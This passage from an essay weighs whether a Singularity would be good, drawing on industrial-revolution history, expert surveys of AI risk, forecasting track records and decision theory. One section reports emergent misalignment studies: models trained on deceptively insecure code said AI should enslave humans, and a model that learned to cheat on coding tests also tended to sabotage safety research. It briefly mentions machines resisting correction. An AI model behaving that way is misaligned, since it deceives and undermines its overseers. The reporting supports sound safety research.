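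David Ricardo, the leading economist of the next generation, at first believed that machinery benefited every class. He retracted this view in a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), where he used an example to show how an employer could gain from a machine while his workers lost.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 to pay wages for a year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, so he can pay the same wages the next year and keep £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages. If the machine goes on earning him £2,000 a year, he has lost nothing, but he can now employ only about 42 per cent as many people as before.

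Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He had imagined a sudden change to make the principle clear, but he expected real inventions to come gradually and to be funded largely from new savings, so they would not reduce the wage fund. He also thought capital would leave a country that refused machinery.

Ricardo's reasoning stands up well. Total employment in Britain grew, but the earnings of more than 200,000 handloom weavers fell by over half in the first decades of the nineteenth century, and power looms eventually took over their trade. Ricardo had identified how machines could hurt workers and the conditions under which they would. He didn't try to judge whether industrialisation as a whole would be good, and he could not have done so from this reasoning.

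### Sixty years of waiting

Historians still disagree about how quickly British workers benefited. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) estimated that wages, adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein used new data on earnings and prices and allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later estimated larger gains. Robert Allen examined the price data behind both series and reached a conclusion closer to Feinstein's.

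Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) sets wages beside what workers produced.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. He was describing the end of a period in which output had risen by almost half and wages by an eighth, and he expected a revolution. Wages then grew faster than output, and by 1900 they were about two and a half times their 1780 level (1.12 × 2.23 ≈ 2.5). So a competent observer could have called industrialisation a failure for workers in 1840 and a success in 1900. The later verdict is better informed, but it was no use to a weaver who was twenty in 1780 and would have been eighty when wages began to catch up.

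Even the figure of 15 per cent may be more impressive than it looks. England's population more than doubled between the 1780s and the 1850s, and in earlier centuries such growth had pushed wages down. Wages that barely rose were an achievement if the alternative to industry was the fall that Malthus would have predicted, but not if it was slower industrialisation with better housing and drains.

Whether a transition looks good also depends on the standard used to judge it. Workers moved to the towns because wages were higher there, but the statistician William Farr calculated in the 1840s that a baby born in Liverpool could expect to live about 26 years, compared with 45 in largely rural Surrey. Liverpool's growth could therefore have counted as progress when measured by wages, but not when measured by length of life.

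These figures cover only people in Britain. The mills of Lancashire needed cotton, and American planters supplied it with slave labour. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Cotton was not the only reason for the increase, but it gave planters a profitable crop and a reason to expand slavery westward. The early Industrial Revolution was a catastrophe for the people they enslaved.

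### Effects nobody had in view

A committee appointed in 1780 to assess the steam engine could have thought of unemployment, smoke and accidents, but not climate change, because experimenters did not show until the 1850s that carbon dioxide traps heat. When people began to worry about burning coal, they mostly worried about running out of it. William Stanley Jevons warned in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain would use up its cheap coal and lose its position in the world.

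The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet. He expected burning coal to take centuries to produce such a rise, and he later welcomed the warming because he thought it would benefit cold countries and help to feed a growing population. Foreseeing the outcome and roughly how it would happen was not enough for him to judge it reliably, since he underestimated its speed and thought it would be good, a view few people would share today.

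Industrial animal farming had an even less likely origin. Chickens kept indoors in winter used to develop weak legs for lack of sunlight. After scientists discovered vitamin D in the early 1920s, farmers could add it to the feed and keep the birds inside all year. In 1923 Cecile Steele, a farmer's wife in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500 by mistake. She kept them, sold them for meat at a good profit, and ordered more the next year. Her neighbours copied her, and many histories of the American chicken industry begin with her.

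That industry also depended on cheap grain, railways, refrigeration and electric light, so it was as much an effect of the Industrial Revolution as higher wages were. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, someone who counts animal suffering could have called industrialisation good in 1900 and should perhaps call it bad now. The people who assessed machinery at the time had no way to allow for this, however much they cared about animals. Ricardo's chapter contained few errors, but it left out the largest benefits and harms.

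### From two cases to a third

Kurzweil's argument that past progress was worth its dangers depends on this record, and the record is short. Suppose every great transition has the same unknown chance of turning out well, and that before looking at any history we think all values of that chance equally likely. If $s$ of the $n$ transitions so far have turned out well, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next one will:

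$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If farming and industry both turned out well, the estimated chance of a good outcome is 3/4. If farming was a mistake and industry was not, it is 2/4, and if both were mistakes, it is 1/4. Adding the origin of language as a third success would raise the highest estimate only to 4/5, which still leaves a one in five chance of a bad outcome. The forecast therefore depends heavily on historical verdicts that are still disputed. It also assumes that all transitions have the same chance of turning out well, which is hard to defend because farming and superintelligence have so little in common. We could enlarge the sample by counting each independent origin of farming separately, but this would teach us mostly about farming.

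The people who judge these transitions were also shaped by them. Everyone who has published an opinion on farming grew up on farmed food, and we judge farming by values that developed in societies it made possible. A scholar who counts libraries as a great gain might never have wanted one in a world of foragers. Diamond recounts that a Kalahari forager, when asked why his people had not taken up farming like their neighbours, said he saw no reason to when there were so many mongongo nuts in the world.

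This doesn't make our verdicts worthless. Many people exist only because the Second World War brought their parents together, and they can still call the war a disaster. But it does mean we should be suspicious when we conclude that history has been leading up to people like us. We should be more suspicious when one side left few descendants to argue its case, as with the foragers whom farmers replaced in much of Europe.

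In the extreme case, a transition leaves nobody to judge it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but nobody has yet drawn a black one, which would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Our survival doesn't show that black balls are rare, because nobody could look back on a transition that killed everyone. Let $q$ be the chance that a great transition kills everyone. The chance of surviving two of them is $(1-q)^2$, which is 0.98 if $q$ is 0.01 and 0.25 if $q$ is 0.5. If we could have observed either outcome, our survival would favour the safer hypothesis by about 4 to 1. But given that someone is looking back, survival is certain on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 to 1. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) coined the term "anthropic shadow"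 for the way our existence hides past risks from us.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning. John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could not have observed anything else, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. If Leslie's example carries over, our survival is evidence that the earlier transitions were safe, but with only two transitions it is weak evidence at best. A much better reason to think that farming was never likely to end the human race is that it spread slowly, and most people went on foraging for thousands of years after it began. That reason does not apply to a superintelligence that could act everywhere within a few years.

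Disasters that leave witnesses don't have this problem, and some have been very large. Farmers who lived close to their animals caught new diseases from them, probably including measles, and over thousands of years their descendants acquired some resistance. After 1492, Europeans carried measles, smallpox and other infections to the Americas, where people had no resistance to them, and whole communities died. This consequence of farming took about ten thousand years to appear. The people it killed had no part in the choice to keep cattle, and for a long time Europeans wrote most of the history.

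A more important difference is that people stayed in charge throughout both transitions. British workers whose wages lagged behind could strike, emigrate and, eventually, vote. Their employers also needed them. On Allen's account, the high profits of the early decades paid for the investment that later raised wages. That investment could raise wages only because somebody had to run the new looms and engines. A Singularity in which machines do everything people can do would remove the need for workers, so the recovery after 1840 is poor evidence that a similar pause in wage growth would end.

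Horses may be a better guide to living through a transition without being in charge of it. Early railways increased the demand for horses, because passengers and goods had to get to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the 1980s that human workers might be replaced in the same way. Someone in 1900 who judged industry by its effect on the number of horses would have seen a century of growth and no sign of the coming decline. Whether the result was bad for horses is again a question in population ethics. Those that remained probably had easier lives than the horses that had pulled ploughs and coal carts, so average welfare may have risen while total welfare fell.

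## What experts expect and how such forecasts have fared

Because there are so few past transitions to learn from, people who want to know how the Singularity will turn out often ask AI specialists. Researchers have surveyed these specialists several times about how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity. Their answers are worth knowing, but we trust forecasters mainly because their earlier forecasts came true, and nobody has a record of forecasting Singularities. People have, however, checked other forecasts about technology, including some recent ones about AI.

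### Dividing up 100 per cent

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) answered. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the average answers, in per cent.

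| Effect on humanity | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | Most cited authors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 17 | 28 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| On balance good | 24 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 28 |
| More or less neutral | 23 | 12 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| On balance bad | 17 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Extremely bad | 18 | 24 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

The probabilities given to the two bad outcomes add up to 31 per cent, which Müller and Bostrom call about one in three. That figure depends heavily on who answered. People from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, thought an extremely bad outcome three times as likely as the most cited authors did.

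Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals how likely AI is to have good or bad outcomes. In 2016 the median probabilities were 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 for a good one, 10 for a bad one and 5 for an extremely bad one. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the project contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59 per cent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

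### Hope and fear in the same person

A respondent can consistently give 40 per cent to "extremely good" and 40 per cent to "extremely bad". She may think the outcome depends on whether the builders can control the machines' goals, and have no idea whether they will. She then holds the conditional view, and she expresses it better with those two numbers than by putting 100 per cent on "neutral". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls a widely spread answer wise and says that expecting a middling outcome makes little sense. The second claim seems too strong, since someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology has a reason to expect a middling outcome.

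The average of a survey's answers doesn't show whether respondents are individually unsure or disagree with each other. Suppose that in one group of ten, everyone gives 50 per cent to "extremely good" and 50 per cent to "extremely bad", while in another, five people are certain of the first outcome and five are certain of the second. Both groups have the same average. But members of the first group agree and are waiting for the same evidence, while half the members of the second are completely wrong and nobody in it thinks they need more evidence.

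Scoring the five answers from +2 to −2 and averaging them gives zero for both groups, and also for a third group whose members all expect AI to make no difference. The difference between the groups matters to a government they advise, because the third group gives it no reason to act, while the first gives it a very strong reason to find out what the outcome depends on.

Much of the spread in the 2023 answers was within individual respondents, who gave weight to both good and bad outcomes. Sixty-eight per cent were net optimists, and 48 per cent of those gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of everyone who answered did both. Net optimists think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but this comparison leaves out how good or bad the outcomes would be, and a gamble that will probably turn out well can still be a poor one if the possible loss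 is large enough.

### The latest figures

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth AI Impacts survey, which was conducted in December 2024. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. Respondents gave an average chance of 18.3 per cent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

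The median can double from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few respondents change their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so. The average rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

Researchers are further apart than either number shows. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examined the answers of the 1,321 people who responded to the general version in 2023. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. In the 2024 round, researchers also disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per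 cent a slower one and 29 per cent the present one.

The American public is less optimistic about AI than the experts are. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults. Portfolio reports that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Respondents could also answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, but that could mean they expected great benefits and great harms or a little of each.

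The news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4 per cent a somewhat negative one and 9.7 per cent, or ten people, an extremely negative one. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the same researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. Many who saw that much risk must therefore have chosen a milder answer when they could choose only one. The sample is small, so the exact percentages matter less than this gap between the two questions.

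The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI is to cause "the end of humanity" before 2050, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Some refused to give a number because, they said, too little is known. That may be the most defensible answer, but an average of the numbers leaves it out.

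### How the question and the sample affect the answer

AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment in several ways and assigned respondents to a wording at random, so chance aside, any differences come from the wording. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent for AI causing such an outcome in any way and 10 per cent for AI causing it through people's inability to control AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because every disaster caused by loss of control is also a disaster caused by AI. Respondents probably gave a higher figure because a specific story made the disaster easier to imagine.

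The wording affects forecast dates even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when all occupations could be automated, their answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team doesn't fully understand it either. The results also depend on how analysts process the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to the few points each respondent gives and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

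The more common complaint is selection bias. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI would be less likely to open the survey. The response rate was 15 per cent, so this could in principle matter a lot. If everyone who didn't answer would have said zero, the true average would be about 2.4 per cent (0.15 × 16.2) rather than 16.2.

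AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that nothing so extreme happened. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about one respondent in ten had taken a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about these effects little or hardly at all gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent.

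This is strong evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the result. It also makes the result less impressive as expert opinion. Publishing research on a subject like image recognition doesn't make someone an expert on humanity's future, and people who could barely remember considering that question gave the same typical answer as people who had.

The choice of experts matters as much as who replies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see new systems first, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on those systems. Academics may be influenced by their field's history. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the field became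 wary of speculation after getting a bad reputation for overpromising, but more recently some methods have worked much better than expected. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which Grace's team drew its names.

Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, unless people had reached it independently. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys. If so, the 241 answers provide little more evidence than one would. Human researchers read the same surveys, though they don't copy them as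 closely.

Even with a perfect sample, we would not know what respondents mean by "good". AI Impacts gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome, and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. If machines permanently took all important decisions away from people but cared for them so well that they lived long and delightful lives, a respondent could count this as permanent disempowerment on one question and as extremely good on another. When he was young, Yudkowsky was prepared to side with the Singularity against humanity, and he might have called some forms of human extinction good.

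Surveys also differ in what they measure. Pew asked about the United States over twenty years, and Cybernews about humanity in the long term, so their figures of 56 and 48.5 per cent do not measure the same opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. That answer depends on both how highly they value leadership and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

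### What happens when someone checks

A common way of marking a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many forecasts would have done better by saying 0.5 every time.

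In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket phones and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list after the deadline. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate in those fields to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronics.

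Kahn and Wiener didn't give numerical probabilities. If "very likely" means 0.9, and we assume that 45 of their 100 forecasts came true, their average score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. For the computing forecasts alone, 80 per cent of which were right, the score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is better than 0.25. This gives some support to people who forecast AI from steady trends in computing power. But Kahn and Wiener were forecasting which devices would exist, and their record is no evidence that they would have been equally good at forecasting how people would use them.

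The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), they report that specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. So expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects, and we can't tell which until we see the results. Nuclear proliferation and border changes are also slow and rare, whereas forecasters of the Singularity are trying to predict fast and frequent change.

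Forecasters can now test some predictions about AI within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions about a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and METR published a result for a new model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The groups differed much more on when the figure would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. People may argue about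 whether METR's tasks resemble real work, but the forecasts can still be scored against its figure.

### A scenario marked by its own writers

The best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, a few months at a time, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, assessed the predictions for 2025 and concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best published result that summer was about 75 per cent.

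At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a quantity forecast to rise by 40 points in a year would have risen by 26. If everything continued at that rate, an event that the scenario placed 30 months after publication would happen after about 46 months (30 ÷ 0.65). This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, even considering that the writers scored it themselves, but it is far from proof that the rest will happen. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, while the intelligence explosion depends on machines speeding up the research that improves them, a stage the scenario had hardly reached.

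*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing and the machines eventually kill everyone. In the other, they slow down in time to regain control, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power over a rich world. The AI Futures Project could grade its 2025 predictions about revenue and programming tests without deciding which ending was likelier, because even perfect accuracy would have been compatible with both.

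### Developers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge the effect of AI even on their own work. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they took by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

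The sample was small, and the programmers knew their own code unusually well, so AI had less to add. The average slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 39 per cent. Still, the programmers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done in a trade they knew well.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now seemed to finish tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both results were also compatible with a slight slowdown. METR doubted these figures because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they thought AI most useful. It thought AI was probably now helping more than the figures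 suggested. The first study's finding about speed was therefore soon out of date, but its finding about self-assessment still matters because many claims about AI rest on self-assessment alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that AI made them about four times as productive, and notes that there are reasons to think this is too high.

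### A result nobody was looking for

The programmers and specialists knew what question they were answering, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported a result that few people had thought to ask about. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned. These included statements that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a bored user. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

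In further tests, training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The cause was apparently the deceit rather than the code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication had not anticipated the effect.

Researchers have since found the effect in many other settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models far smaller than GPT-4o on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, and raised the share of misaligned answers to about 40 per cent. OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model that seems to correspond to a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored the model.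 Late in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour didn't appear.

These findings are a rare measured case of unawareness. If a survey in 2023 had asked researchers to list what could go wrong with a superintelligence, hardly any could have listed this problem, so they had not given it a probability at all. That is different from a poor forecast, such as when an expert gives an event a 1 per cent chance and it then happens. The cure was also unexpected, which fits Merton's remark that surprises needn't be bad. Researchers found both the problem and the cure through cheap experiments on systems that could do little damage, but they could not count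 on doing the same with a surprise that appears only in machines more capable than people.

### Marking a forecast of goodness

Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted pocket phones, and anyone can confirm this without a theory of what makes a life good. People still disagree about whether the phones have been good for teenagers, long after the forecast's deadline. If Kahn and Wiener had also given a probability of 0.8 that pocket phones would make young people's lives better, nobody could say today whether their Brier score should be 0.04 (if the forecast was right) or 0.64 (if it was wrong).

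To score a forecast that something will be good, we need an agreed standard for setting $o$. If a forager had given farming a 0.8 chance of being good for humanity, someone who ranks worlds by total welfare might give him a score of 0.04, and someone who ranks them by average welfare might give him 0.64. More forecasts from foragers wouldn't help, because their record could be excellent by one standard and terrible by the other.

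A forecast also can't be scored until its outcome is complete, or at least stable. An observer who scored forecasts about British industry by workers' wages would have favoured the pessimists in 1840 and the optimists in 1900. The effects of the Singularity may continue for as long as there are minds, so a final score may never be possible. Extinction is an exception because it is clearly defined and irreversible, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival to a given date is easy to confirm, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast that put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent.

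Forecasters can make progress by predicting particular benefits and harms instead of whether the singularity will be good overall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts over three rounds, which let them revise their answers after seeing those of others. The experts judged that, if development continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, such as a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. The risks are surely not independent, but if they were, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. People may argue about whether AI caused a particular disaster, but by 2031 it should be fairly clear whether the experts were far too gloomy.

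Deaths, wages, years of healthy life and hours of free time can all be counted. A forecaster with a good record on such measures would be worth listening to about the early stages of a Singularity. But to judge the outcome good or bad, someone would still have to decide how much each measure matters compared with the others and with anything nobody thought to measure, and accurate forecasting gives her no special authority to decide that.

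## Whether to proceed, slow down or wait without a verdict

Governments and companies have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, and how fast, even if nobody can tell them whether the result would be good. They can't avoid the decision by postponing it, because engineers keep working in the meantime. But people often decide sensibly without a verdict. A couple unsure whether they would like living abroad, for example, can rent out their house instead of selling it, so that they can move back if they don't.

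### Easy to change, hard to judge

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they usually learn what harm it does only once it is hard to change. He noted that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Tarring the roads soon solved that problem, but by the time people understood what cars do to cities and the air, millions of people relied on cars to get to work.

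Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. On this advice, a country that can't predict its demand for electricity should add small power stations one at a time rather than commit to a giant one that takes fifteen years to build.

The dilemma is worse for superintelligence, because late changes to a machine that resists correction may be impossible rather than just expensive. Collingridge's advice still helps people choose how to build one, since it favours machines they can study and switch off. It helps less in deciding whether to build one at all, unless we know that some superintelligence would stay correctable.

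### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose officials are considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. If they wait and learn that the dam is worth building, they can still build it, but if they build it and later learn that the valley was worth more than the electricity, they can't get the valley back. This counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value".

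Suppose that going ahead with the Singularity now yields +100 with a probability of 0.6 and −100 with a probability of 0.4, and that never going ahead yields zero. The expected value of going ahead now is 60 − 40 = 20. Now suppose that waiting ten years lowers the value of every outcome by 10 but reveals whether the Singularity would be good or bad. People would then go ahead only if it would be good, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50. If waiting reveals nothing, they would go ahead on the same odds, and the expected value of waiting is 20 − 10 = 10.

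So waiting helps only if it teaches, and in this example it has to teach a good deal. Suppose it produces a test that gives the right answer with probability $r$, and people proceed only if the test says that the outcome will be good. Waiting is then worth

$$100(0.6r) - 100 \times 0.4(1-r) - 10 = 100r - 50$$

A test that is right 70 per cent of the time makes waiting worth 20, which is no better than going ahead at once.

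Option value is especially useful to people who have no verdict. In an earlier example with the same payoffs, the evidence was consistent with any probability of a good outcome between 0.3 and 0.8, so the expected value could be positive or negative. The table adds the option of waiting for a perfect test.

| Probability of a good outcome | Proceed now | Never proceed | Wait, learn, then decide |
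|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −40 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0 | 70 |

Waiting is best for anyone who puts the probability that the Singularity would be good between 0.1 and 0.9. People who disagree sharply about that probability could therefore still agree to wait, and every rule that Mogensen compares would support them. With a test that is right only 80 per cent of the time, though, waiting is best only between 0.3 and 0.7, and someone who puts the probability at 0.8 should go ahead at once.

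The value of waiting also depends on the choice staying open. Suppose a rival might build a superintelligence during the ten years and, because it takes less care, would have only a 0.4 probability of a good outcome. Being overtaken is then worth −20, before the loss from waiting is subtracted. In the original example, with a perfect test, waiting is better than proceeding only if the chance of being overtaken is below 37.5 per cent.

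Some things would be easier to learn than others. Engineers can find out whether a method of control works on present machines. They may also discover by accident outcomes that nobody had thought of, as researchers did when they trained a model on insecure code, but they couldn't know whether they had found them all. If Paul is right about transformative experience, even a century of study might not help people say what it is like to live as a merged mind.

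### Who has to prove what

There are two rival principles for acting without proof. One is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild form of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where they agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin endorsed a stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new activity. Under this form, nobody could build a superintelligence before showing that it was safe.

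The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including restraint, because restraint can do serious harm too. Roden made a similar point about posthumans, and American drug regulation shows that both approval and delay can be harmful. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, which spared most American children the birth defects it was causing in Europe. But the same agency approved beta-blockers years later than European regulators did, and heart patients died who might have lived. Harm from delay is less visible than the harm thalidomide did, because nobody can say which patients an earlier approval would have saved.

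Max More proposed a proactionary principle in 2004. He argued that people should be free to innovate, that they should weigh the harm done by a restriction as carefully as the harm done by an invention, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it. This principle suits inventions that fail on a small scale, because people can learn from the failures, but it is a poor rule when the first failure might kill everyone.

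Neither side can prove its case about the Singularity, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose. Choosing between the strong principles therefore decides whether to proceed, and people will probably choose the one that suits what they already believe.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued more narrowly in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that people should relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. He singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, an engineered plague can spread, and a small group might make one without rare materials or a large factory. Joy was encouraged that the United States had voluntarily given up biological weapons. His argument requires only that some technologies are too dangerous to develop, whatever else they offer, so he didn't need to judge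 the Singularity as a whole.

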